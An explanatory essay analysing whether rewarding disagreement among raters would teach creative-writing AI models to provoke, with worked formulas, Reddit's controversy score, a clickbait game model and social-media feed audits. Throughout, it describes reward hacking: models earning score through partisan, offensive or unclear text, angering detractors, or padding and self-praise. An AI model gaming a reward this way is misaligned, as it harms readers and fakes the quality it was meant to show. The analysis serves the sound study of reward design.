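# Would rewarding divided reactions teach creative AI to provoke instead of write well?

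## What does it mean to reward a creative model for dividing its readers?

A variance reward is a training score for generative AI that rises when readers' ratings of the same work spread further apart. When developers train models to write stories or make pictures, they aim for high average approval, and critics complain that this favours inoffensive work that hardly anyone loves. Rewarding disagreement might counter that tendency, but readers disagree about a piece of writing for many reasons, and only some of them concern its quality.

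### Training on preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This lets it continue a story, but it takes preference training to push the model toward continuing the story well. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the usual procedure in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. People compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs in place of a human judge. The first model then writes, the reward model scores the result, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers want a reward model because this loop runs far more times than any panel of readers could score.

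Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into scores. Each response gets a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores predict an even split. A gap of 0.4 predicts that about 60% of people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of 2.2 predicts that about 90% do. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

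This setup records disagreement poorly. Fang and colleagues note that developers usually collapse a split vote into one majority label, so a six-to-four preference enters the data as if it were ten-to-zero. Keeping the proportions helps only somewhat, because the formula can express a split only as a smaller gap between scores. That gap is about zero when two stories have equally large groups of passionate supporters, and also when every reader is indifferent to both.

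For creative writing, the preferences often come from internet votes. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users reply to prompts with stories, and used each story's upvote score as the signal of quality. Their main method, direct preference optimization, adjusts the writing model without a separate reward model, so that the preferred story in each pair becomes more likely relative to the other. They avoided a reward model partly because subjective judgments make it hard to build a robust one for creative writing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), by contrast, uses a reward model as its reference scorer. That model has 32 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on preferences derived from votes on human-written Reddit stories.

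A mean-preference reward, meaning a training score equal to the average rating or approval a work receives, can favour work that nobody minds. Suppose ten readers rate two stories from 1 to 10. All ten give the first story a 7. Five give the second a 10 and five give it a 2, for a mean of 6. The reward puts the first story ahead, although half the readers thought the second one perfect. Over many such choices, the model drifts toward stories with nothing in them that half the readers would dislike, which may also remove what the other half loved. Something similar happens with image models. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) found that a popular reward model for pictures gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15. One painting is weak evidence, but they also found that reward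 models mark down deliberately ugly images even when the prompt asked for ugliness. They describe the target of such training as an imaginary person with the mean preference of the whole species, and they cite the team behind the image model Flux Krea, who argued that averaging tastes produces a compromise that makes nobody happy.

### Adding the spread

The simplest variance reward keeps the mean and adds a bonus for disagreement:

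R = mean + w × SD

Here SD is the standard deviation of readers' ratings of one work, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The designer chooses the weight w. In the example above, the story with ten 7s has an SD of zero, so it scores 7 whatever w is. Every rating of the other story is 4 points from its mean of 6, so its SD is 4 and it scores 6 + 4w. The two stories tie at w = 0.25, and at w = 0.5 the divisive story scores 8 to the other's 7. Setting w to zero gives the mean-preference reward, and a negative w would penalise division.

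The five 10s and five 2s show a polarised reception, with many high ratings, many low ones and few between. A large SD can also occur without polarisation. If ten readers each give a different rating on the ten-point scale, the SD is about 2.9, but the readers do not divide into camps.

Spread comes from the readers as well as the work. Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, analysed 624,320 book reviews and found that online reviews carry up to ten times more information about the reviewer than about the book. The contents of a professionally published book did not predict whether a randomly chosen reader would enjoy it, though experienced reviewers' verdicts generalised better than casual readers' did. So nearly any book has some spread, and part of it depends on who happened to read the book. That makes small panels a poor basis for a variance reward.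 *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) similarly argues that when readers of creative writing agree at close to chance level, the winner of a majority vote is an artifact of the particular sample. The paper recommends studying the whole distribution of preferences, including the types of reader behind it. A designer comparing the SDs of two stories would need many readers for each, with a similar mix of readers for both.

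### Three quantities that share a name

Researchers use "variance", "diversity" and "uncertainty" loosely, so readers can mistake a proposal about one quantity for a proposal about another. The SD in the formula measures how much readers disagree about a single work, so calculating it requires many people to read that work. Since no developer can have many people read every draft, a reward model would have to predict the SD. Ordinary reward models do this poorly. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports that they predict similar reward distributions whether annotators agreed or disagreed. The paper explores models that are trained on all the annotators' labels and output a mean and a variance for each response.

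Fang and colleagues prove that pairwise comparisons alone can't determine the scale of the means and SDs a model learns. Doubling every mean and SD leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A ranking by mean + w × SD also stays the same, since both terms double. But nobody could read an SD of 4 from such a model as four points on a rating scale, or set a sensible minimum for the mean. The researchers show that two coarse labels for each response, marking whether its quality clears a low threshold and a high one, are enough to determine both the mean and the SD. In their experiments the labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so the fix doesn't necessarily bring in more human opinion.

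Variety among a model's outputs is different from disagreement among readers. It is measured across many works that one model writes for one prompt. Chung and colleagues define it as the average distance between pairs of outputs, and they train for it by giving extra weight to preferred stories that differ from the other stories written for the same prompt. A model could write a hundred very different stories that every reader rates 7, or write the same inflammatory story a hundred times and divide its readers each time. Rewards for novelty and variety have their own problems, but they are not variance rewards in the sense used here.

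The reward model's own uncertainty shrinks when it gets more data. If a story is unlike anything in the training set, the model's score for it may be little better than a guess, even if every human reader would find the story dull. But more data doesn't remove differences in taste. A thousand more ratings of a divisive novel would only measure the division more precisely.

Disagreement and uncertainty are easy to confuse in practice because a single number can stand for both. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that refines random noise into a score, and repeats this many times for the same response to produce a collection of scores. They designed it to represent judgments with several peaks, which a single score or a bell curve cannot do. When compared with repeated human annotations, the collections did become more multi-peaked as human disagreement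 grew. But the paper also treats the spread as uncertainty, and uses it to reject unreliable judgments and to score responses by a lower confidence bound, which falls further below the mean as the spread widens. A variance reward built on the same spread would instead increase as the spread widened, and would probably reward some text only because the reward model could not score it reliably.

### Reddit's "controversial" sort

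A rule that ranks writing by how evenly it divides people has been in public use for years. Reddit users vote posts and comments up or down, and the site offers a "controversial" ordering alongside its others. Wang, Zhu and Yang (2023), in *ControversialQA*, take the formula from Reddit's archived code:

controversy = (upvotes + downvotes)^(smaller count ÷ larger count)

The programmer blairanderson (2014), in *Reddit Algorithm in Ruby*, reproduced a file of Reddit's database code that contains the same rule, with the addition that the score is zero if either count is zero. The same file defines the ordinary score as upvotes minus downvotes. Working both through for a few cases gives:

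| Upvotes | Downvotes | Ordinary score | Controversy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 190 | 10 | 180 | 1.3 |
| 150 | 50 | 100 | 5.8 |
| 120 | 80 | 40 | 34.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 190 | −180 | 1.3 |

The controversy score rises steeply as the vote approaches an even split, and among evenly split posts it is higher for those with more votes. It has no term for approval, so a post that 95% of voters liked gets the same 1.3 as one that 95% disliked. The variance reward favours division less strongly. If an upvote counts as 1 and a downvote as 0, an even split has a mean of 0.5 and an SD of 0.5, while a vote of 190 to 10 has a mean of 0.95 and an SD of 0.22. The evenly split post scores higher than the popular one only when w, the weight on the SD, exceeds about 1.6.

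The published code may not closely match what Reddit runs today. Hessel and Lee (2019), in *Something's Brewing! Early Prediction of Controversy-causing Posts from Discussion Features*, asked the company how the sort worked, but it could not provide details. They then labelled posts in six communities by percentage of upvotes and compared the labels with Reddit's own controversial listings from 2018. In the hardest version of the test, the match ranged from 88 to 97, where 100 is perfect agreement, but they had left out some communities where the match was weaker, including one for political discussion. So the live sort did follow the split in votes, whatever its exact formula. Reddit also has a separate "controversial" flag for comments. *Controversial information spreads faster and further in Reddit* (2020) says the flag requires at least seven votes and a ratio of up- and downvotes between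 0.4 and 0.6. Lemmy, an open-source forum platform, also had the published formula in its code as of January 2025.

Reddit's sort only reorders what people have already written, but a training reward changes what the model writes next, so it matters a good deal what kind of writing ranks highest. Wang and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 questions from the r/AskReddit section, each with its most controversial answer, including a complaint about gift cards as Christmas presents, a viewer's confession that *Breaking Bad* was too slow to finish, and a claim that 9/11 was an inside job. Controversy did not correlate strongly with labels such as hate or offensiveness, whether the labels came from software or from human annotators, who labelled 500 of the question-and-answer pairs. The post *getting a feel for changes of karma and controversy* applied the formula to the Effective Altruism Forum,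 a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. Its author expected partisan topics at the top, but many of the top posts criticised organisations, norms or individual people. One commenter replied that they downvote only when they think a post should never have been written, and often upvote posts they disagree with, but a vote count doesn't record these reasons.

### Four ways to divide ten readers

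Ratings of fiction lose the same information. Consider four invented stories, each of which gets five 10s and five 2s.

- A widow lists the contents of her late husband's shed, and the story consists entirely of the list. Some readers find a whole marriage in it and think so even more on a second reading, while others see an inventory and get bored. Here the division comes from distinctive quality, merit that some readers value highly, on reflection, for what the work does as art.
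- A doctor helps a patient die, and the narrator plainly approves. The prose is competent and ordinary. Readers who support assisted dying rate it high and opponents rate it low, so the division comes from controversy, a dispute that existed before the story did.
- An office comedy hangs its jokes on an ethnic slur. Half the readers laugh and half give it a 2 without considering whether the jokes are well made. Offence, a reaction to a perceived violation of moral or social norms, is distinct from finding a work bad.
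- A detective story prints its paragraphs in reverse order, though nothing in the plot gains from the reversal. Some readers admire the trick and others notice the routine mystery underneath. The reversal is a gimmick, a device that impresses at first sight and adds little on closer reading.

Real stories mix these kinds of division. A reader who hates the shed story may call the list a gimmick, and Lolita's admirers and enemies have never agreed about which kind that novel causes. Hessel and Lee are right that controversy is not necessarily a bad thing, and the assisted-dying story could be a good one. But at w = 0.5 all four stories score 8, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer the first. If the other three are easier to write, a model could raise its score through provocation, meaning content made to draw a strong reaction, even a hostile one. Machine-learning researchers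 call this reward hacking, where the measured score goes up without the result it was meant to measure.

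## What does a variance reward pay for, and why is provocation a cheap way to earn it?

The reward R = mean + w × SD is the same for works with the same ratings, so its effect on a writing model depends on which works divide readers and how hard each is to write. Suppose ten readers rate four works from 1 to 10. A competent story gets ten 7s. A distinctive story gets five 10s from readers who love it and five 4s from readers who find it slow. A partisan monologue that flatters one side of the immigration debate gets five 10s from that side and five 4s from the other. An offensive piece gets five 9s from readers who laugh at its jokes and five 1s from readers who feel insulted.

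| Work | Mean | SD | R | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Distinctive | 7 | 3 | 7 + 3w | 7.75 | 8.5 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Partisan | 7 | 3 | 7 + 3w | 7.75 | 8.5 | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| Offensive | 5 | 4 | 5 + 4w | 6 | 7 | 9 | 13 | 17 |

When w is zero, the competent, distinctive and partisan works all score 7. Any positive w puts the distinctive story ahead of the competent one, as the designer wanted, but it puts the partisan piece ahead by the same amount. No choice of w can therefore separate the distinctive story from the partisan piece.

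The offensive piece ties the competent story at w = 0.5 and the distinctive story at w = 2. When w is above 2, it scores highest of the four, although it has the lowest mean and no reader gave it a 10.

These tie points depend on the invented ratings. A divisive work ties a unanimous one when w equals the difference between their means divided by the divisive work's SD, which here is (7 − 5)/4, or 0.5. A designer can't treat 0.5 as a safe limit, because a milder offensive piece with five 9s and five 4s has a mean of 6.5 and an SD of 2.5, so it overtakes the competent story once w exceeds 0.2.

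### When angrier detractors raise the score

The example compares finished works, but training also changes works gradually, so it matters what happens to R when the people who dislike a story come to dislike it more. Suppose a share p of readers rate a work h and the rest rate it l, with h above l. The mean is ph + (1 − p)l. Admirers sit (1 − p)(h − l) above the mean and detractors sit p(h − l) below it. Averaging the squares of those distances gives p(1 − p)(h − l)², and the SD is the square root of that. So

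R = ph + (1 − p)l + w√(p(1 − p))(h − l)

Lowering l by one point takes 1 − p off the mean and adds w√(p(1 − p)) through the SD. The gain is larger than the loss when

w > √((1 − p)/p)

Past that point, the model can raise its score by making detractors angrier, even if nobody likes the work any better.

| Share of admirers (p) | Value of w above which angrier detractors raise R |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2 |
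| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 95% | 0.23 |

The threshold falls as the work gets more popular. When there are few detractors, their ratings hardly affect the mean, but each rating is far from it and adds a lot to the SD. With w = 0.5 and ten readers, a story with nine 10s and one 4 scores 10.3. If the one detractor angrily gives it a 1 instead, the score rises to 10.45. A story with ten 10s scores only 10, so at this weight the reward is higher for a story that enrages one reader in ten than for a story that everybody thought perfect.

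For any positive w, some divided pattern of ratings earns a higher R than unanimous 10s. For a given mean, the SD is largest when every rating is either a 1 or a 10, so the highest possible R comes from a mix of the two. The best share of 10s is ½ + 1/(2√(1 + w²)), which is about 95% at w = 0.5 and about 85% at w = 1.

With any spread of ratings, not just two camps, slightly lowering one reader's rating raises R if that rating is already more than SD/w below the mean. At w = 1, this applies to every reader whose rating is more than one SD below the mean.

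The formula also rewards the model for pleasing admirers. Raising h by a point always adds exactly 1 more to R than lowering l by a point does. With an even split and w = 2, a point gained from the admirers adds 1.5 and a point lost from the detractors adds 0.5. But admirers who already give a 10 can't go any higher. Even below that ceiling, losing a point from the detractors is the more efficient way to raise R in this example if it takes less than a third as much effort as gaining one from the admirers.

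Rewarding the variance instead of the standard deviation would make the problem worse. The threshold becomes w > 1/(2p(h − l)), which falls as the gap between the two camps grows. With an even split, it is 1/3 when the gap is 3 points and 1/6 when the gap is 6. Each further point of hostility therefore adds more to the reward than the one before.

### Careless ratings and unclear prose

Some spread comes from people who rate a work without reading it. If eight readers give the competent story a 7 and two people who haven't read it give it a 1 and a 10, the mean falls to 6.7 and the SD rises from 0 to 2.1. At w = 0.5, the score rises from 7 to 7.75.

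Some evidence suggests that readers' carelessness depends on the text. This matters because equal carelessness about every text would do little harm, since the extra spread would raise most scores by similar amounts. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same chatbot exchange more than once and given it scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases, and judged that in 25 of them the annotator had no real preference to report. One annotator gave a greeting and its stock reply a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, annotators seem to have made up a preference on the spot. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model an 87 and later a 54, perhaps because the answer can look balanced or evasive. Inattention doesn't explain all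 of this, since inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, all the inconsistencies on generic content were of the no-preference kind. If stories work the same way, a text so bland that readers have no opinion of it could get scattered ratings, and a variance reward would then favour some of the dull writing it was supposed to remove. But the study looked at chat, and a reader who finishes a whole story probably has some opinion about it.

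Unclear writing can divide readers too. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a study of toxic comment labelling, lists problems in the text itself and unclear instructions among the causes, alongside differences between raters and plain randomness. *Diverging Preferences* reports hand-labelled causes for disagreements in two datasets of chatbot responses, often with more than one cause per case. Length figured in 38% of disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Ambiguous requests figured in 20% and 22%, and errors in 14% and 24%, partly because some annotators miss a mistake that others catch. Aesthetic taste, the cause that a variance reward for fiction is meant to reward, figured in only 14% and 22%, though it would presumably figure more often if every request were for a story. A model could still increase the spread in ratings by rambling, by leaving it unclear who is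 speaking, or by writing a plot hole that half the readers notice.

Some developers discard contested outputs instead of rewarding them. *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a rule for training with two judges. When the judges strongly disagree about an output, the rule replaces its reward with the average reward of the other outputs in its group, so that the model learns neither to favor nor to avoid it. The reasoning is that an average of two conflicting scores matches neither judge's opinion. A variance reward would train the model to favor many of the same outputs.

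### Which divisive works training finds first

If distinctive and partisan works score the same, the outcome depends on which the model writes first, because training can only reinforce what the model has written. Suppose, to use invented rates, that the original model writes a partisan piece in one of every 20 attempts and a distinctive story in one of every 1,000, and that training compares 16 attempts at a time. A batch then has a 56% chance of containing a partisan piece and a 1.6% chance of containing a distinctive story. After a few updates, the model writes partisan pieces more often, and switching to distinctive stories would not raise its reward.

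Researchers have seen this kind of lock-in on other tasks. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how reasoning models trained with common methods settle on one solution once they have found it and stop exploring alternatives. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this narrowing to the objective itself, since maximising expected reward gives no credit for keeping several good answers available.

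Models trained to write have also learned shortcuts. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model trained on an ordinary reward model's scores wrote responses 45% longer than those of a model trained by the paper's own method, with about seven times as much unneeded explanation or self-praise. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) reports that its long-form model padded texts with lightly reworded repetition to reach the required length, despite penalties for overlap, and that its reward model mildly favored sophisticated-sounding terms. Both rewards were meant to track good writing, so these results are evidence about shortcuts in general, not about provocation.

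Provocation seems a likely shortcut because it takes so little text. A model can add an insult or a political jab to almost any story in one sentence, while a distinctive story needs many choices to work together, and most attempts at one will be odd. Which shortcut is easiest also depends on the model. A model trained to avoid slurs may almost never write one, so it would probably produce partisan or confusing stories long before offensive ones.

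### "Clickbait vs. Quality"

Economists and computer scientists have worked out what happens when tricks and quality both raise a score and tricks cost less. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model a platform where two or more creators compete for attention. Each creator makes one piece of content and chooses two things about it: its quality, q, and its level of tricks, g, where tricks might be clickbait headlines or offensive language. Their simplest example uses three formulas:

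- engagement = q + g
- creator's cost = q + γg, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1
- reader's benefit = q − g/t + α

So tricks and quality raise engagement equally, but tricks take less effort. Immorlica and colleagues point out that making a tweet more sensational means changing a few words, while improving its quality might take hours of fact-checking. In the third formula, t is the reader's tolerance for tricks, and α is the benefit of content made with no effort.

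In the game, creators first choose their content. When a reader arrives, the platform picks the piece with the highest engagement score among those that give this reader a benefit of at least zero, since readers leave anything below that. A creator earns 1 if the platform picks their piece, and the cost of making it is subtracted either way. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no creator can do better by changing strategy alone. The creators have to randomise, because a rival could narrowly beat any predictable choice.

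If readers never left, creators would use only tricks, which raise engagement with less effort than quality does. But readers do leave, so a creator who wants to add tricks also has to add enough quality to make them stay. With t = 1 and α = 1, readers will tolerate one unit of tricks in a piece of zero quality and three units in a piece of quality 2. Immorlica and colleagues prove that tricks and quality therefore rise together at equilibrium when all readers have the same tolerance and tricks take some effort to produce. When tolerances differ, content falls along several curves, one for each level of tolerance, and tricks and quality rise together along each curve.

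They also checked the prediction against survey answers from 1,730 Twitter users about tweets in their feeds, using the tweet author's apparent anger to measure the trick and the number of favourites to measure quality. The correlation between the two was 0.13 in the feed ranked by engagement and 0.09 in the chronological one. This supports the prediction only weakly, especially since anger may itself attract favourites.

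Extra quality doesn't necessarily benefit readers. In the example with t = 1 and α = 1, the piece with quality 2 and three units of tricks gives its reader zero benefit, because the creator has used as many tricks as the reader will tolerate at that quality. Under random recommendation, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and the reader would get a benefit of α. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when readers are alike and α is positive, engagement ranking always leaves them worse off than random recommendation. Readers who are alike also get lower-quality content on average than they would from an idealised ranking by quality, unless tricks take no effort. Quality falls further when tricks take more effort, because creators keep using them and have less effort left for anything else.

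When readers differ enough in tolerance, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than quality ranking, because each creator aims at a narrow group, can win only a few readers, and so invests very little. But it produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking when readers are alike. In a second example, based on watch time, Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of reader where engagement ranking leaves readers better off than random recommendation.

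A writing model in training is in a similar position to the creators, since some texts take far more attempts and adjustment to reach than others. But unlike the creators' readers, paid raters don't leave. Somebody who would have closed the book on page two reads on and gives it a 1. Below the threshold derived earlier, that 1 lowers R, so the mean term restrains the writing model much as departing readers restrain the creators. Above the threshold, the 1 raises R, and nothing in the formula forces the writing model to make up for its provocations with quality. In that respect, a variance reward with a large w is more vulnerable to provocation than engagement ranking is in the model of creators, though real feeds may have behaved differently.

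### The noisy TV

Researchers ran into a related problem with exploring agents, which are programs that learn by acting in an environment. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces the problem to 1991, when the original version of artificial curiosity rewarded an agent for errors in its own predictions. The reward was meant to send the agent to places it hadn't explored, where it would predict badly.

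But agents also predict badly for other reasons. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) lists four causes of bad predictions: too little experience, real randomness, missing information or a model too simple for the task, and a learning process that fails to find the right answer. Only the lack of experience is worth rewarding. In the usual thought experiment, the agent comes across a television showing static. It can never predict the next frame, so it can keep collecting reward for as long as it watches.

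*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward of 1 for reaching it. Without a curiosity bonus, the agent never found the goal, and with one it typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a TV and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if training ran long enough.

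The problem is still a standard test. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a grid where one half is predictable and the other shows random patterns. After 35,000 steps, an agent with the 1991 reward had an average prediction error of 7.1 on the predictable half, about the same as the lowest possible error on the random half (7.07).

The comparison with readers has limits, because their disagreement about a novel isn't random noise. But prediction error and reader disagreement both have several sources, and rewarding the total favours whichever source is easiest to increase. The first remedy for the noisy TV, rewarding only errors that shrink as the agent learns, is hard to apply to fiction because readers may go on disagreeing about a good book for a century. A later remedy excludes whatever the agent can't influence. This works for an ordinary TV but fails once the agent has a remote control,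 because the agent then causes the static itself. A writing model always has this kind of control, since it chooses every word that readers react to.

### Small weights, fixed prompts and drift penalties

A defender of the variance reward can reply that a careful designer would keep w small, and a small w does considerably limit the incentive to offend. At w = 0.25 the distinctive story scores 7.75, the competent story 7 and the offensive piece 6, which is the order most people would want. Angering detractors at this weight raises the score only when more than 94% of readers are admirers, and then only slightly. If 95% of readers give a story a 10, driving the other 5% from 4 down to 1 adds about 0.01.

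A small w leaves the partisan piece tied with the distinctive story. The competent story with two careless raters scores 7.2, ahead of the same story with ten attentive ones. A small w also gives less help to the riskiest good work. At w = 0.25, the earlier story with five 10s and five 2s only ties the competent one. A designer who wants that kind of story has to raise w, which also raises the offensive piece's score. Scoring only the admirers' ratings would remove the reward for anger, but the partisan piece would still tie the distinctive story.

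Training on a fixed set of prompts takes away the model's choice of subject. If the algorithm compares only stories written for the same prompt, no story gains an advantage from a prompt that would divide readers whatever the model wrote, such as one about assisted dying. This works like the remedy that ignores what the agent can't influence, and it has the same weakness, because the model can still add divisive material itself. Given a prompt about a widow clearing out a shed, it can have her find a campaign sign and give a speech about it.

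Most developers already use the third restraint, a penalty for drifting from the original model, called a KL penalty. During training, they subtract from the reward an amount that grows as the model's probabilities move away from where they started, multiplied by a strength, β. This helps with ordinary reward models. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a model trained with the penalty performed much better than one trained without it. In *ODIN* (2024), a stronger penalty stopped responses from growing too long, but it also kept the model close to its starting point and lowered its win score against other models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that even a tiny penalty prevents total collapse into bad outputs, but that the balance point can come arbitrarily close to collapse as the penalty shrinks.

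Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the result also depends on how common extreme errors are in the reward. If they are rare enough, the best policy under a looser penalty can reach very high true quality. If they are more common, a model can collect enormous reward while being no better than it was at the start. In the reward models they measured, extreme errors appeared to be rare enough. A variance reward computed from real ratings has no extreme errors either, because ratings from 1 to 10 can't have an SD above 4.5. But moderate errors are enough to put the offensive piece ahead of the competent story. At w = 1, the offensive piece's spread adds only 4 points to its score, moving it from 2 points below the story to 2 points above.

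*GARDO* (2025) gives a formula that makes it possible to work out what the penalty would do to the four works. At the theoretical optimum, the odds between two outputs are

final odds = original odds × e^(difference in reward ÷ β)

When two outputs have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and training leaves their relative odds unchanged. In the invented example from before, partisan pieces make up 5% of the original model's output and distinctive stories 0.1%, and the rest is assumed to be competent stories. With w = 1 and all rewards divided by ten, partisan and distinctive works score 1.0 and competent ones 0.7. At β = 0.1, the optimal model writes about 51% partisan pieces, 48% competent stories and 1% distinctive ones. At β = 0.01, the value *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) used to train an image generator, the output is about 98% partisan and 2% distinctive, with almost no competent stories.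 A stronger penalty reduces the shift away from competent stories, but at every strength the model writes 50 partisan pieces for each distinctive one.

Real training may not preserve even the 2%. An abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, reports that with a weak penalty and equal rewards, the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few outputs. *ARMOR* (2026) explains why the usual penalty doesn't prevent a model from narrowing. It penalizes the model for writing things the original model would rarely write, but only slightly for abandoning things it used to write. A model can therefore collapse onto a shortcut with little penalty if the original model already took that shortcut fairly often. The penalty is much better at stopping bizarre text than at stopping a familiar kind of provocation, and a distinctive story that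 the original model almost never wrote would be penalized more like the bizarre text.

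## What did ranking by engagement do to social media feeds?

Social media companies have rewarded strong reactions for years through engagement-based ranking, which orders content by predicted clicks, replies, shares or viewing time. Like a variance reward, this ranking can give credit for a reaction whatever caused it. In the *Clickbait vs. Quality* model, readers leave anything that isn't worth their time, so creators have to limit their tricks. Real readers may instead stay and argue, and several research teams have measured what the feeds then show them.

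### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared two versions of the same people's feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users of Twitter, now called X, who installed a browser extension. For each user they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then went through all of these tweets in random order. For each one, they judged which emotions the author expressed, reported what they felt themselves, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether its author was hostile to the other political side.

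The chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects whom each user chose to follow. If someone follows angry people, both feeds will contain angry tweets, so only the difference between the feeds counts as an effect of the algorithm.

Milli and colleagues give these differences in standard deviations of the chronological tweets, which puts questions with different scales in a common unit. This unit doesn't measure disagreement among readers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

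| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 SD. They expressed more sadness (+0.22 SD) and anxiety (+0.23 SD). After reading them, users felt worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (+0.08 SD).

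Anger rose more than the other emotions, and it rose most in political tweets, where users valued the algorithm's choices less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement feed. The researchers had predicted that this feed would make users happier and less angry, because companies test their feeds for whether users come back. Users did report more happiness (+0.12), but they also reported more of every other emotion measured, including anger. This suggests that the risk of losing readers restrains provocation less than it does in the model of creators. That risk may still restrain it somewhat, since users valued the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall and may have put up with the political ones for the sake of the rest.

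The results are fairly solid for what they cover. The team registered its hypotheses in advance, the significant effects remained significant after correcting for testing 26 outcomes, and GPT-4's labels for the tweets showed a similar pattern to the readers' own. But the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit recorded each feed at a single moment. People may also have already learned to write what the algorithm promoted, which would have made the comparison feed angrier and caused the audit to understate the long-run effect.

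### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues used their survey to simulate a feed based on stated preferences, meaning what people say they want to see rather than what they react to. They took the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see such tweets, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. The selected tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed.

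This feed showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The fall in partisan content likewise came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the reader's opponents. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed.

Some people therefore still want hostility toward opponents when asked, rather than only clicking on it by reflex. Milli and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference showed users less from their own racial or religious group than ranking by engagement did. They suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than racial or religious loyalty. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify distinctive quality by collecting considered judgments, because a partisan reader can still want an attack on the other side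 after some thought.

The effect also depends on whose answers count. A tweet can succeed in personal feeds without approval from the people it attacks, because their feeds can show them something else. A reward for a writing model usually pools everyone's answers. Suppose five people from each side use the same scale, and a tweet attacking one side gets five 1s and five −1s. Its mean is 0, the same as for a dull tweet that leaves all ten indifferent, and lower than the 0.3 for a mild joke that three people want and seven don't care about. A mean-preference reward would therefore rank the joke first. The SD of the attack's scores is 1, so a variance reward ranks it above the dull tweet at any positive w, and above the joke when w is above about 0.55. Including opponents in the average discourages one-sided attacks, but a variance reward weakens this effect.

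Milli and colleagues also tried breaking ties in favor of tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side, but it relied on a separate judgment of hostility that neither clicks nor preferences supplied. All of these simulations used only about 20 tweets per user, around half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with many more tweets to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that users would welcome.

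### When a reply is an argument

A more recent audit also found a gap between what people react to and what they care about. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and security, and compared the labels with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

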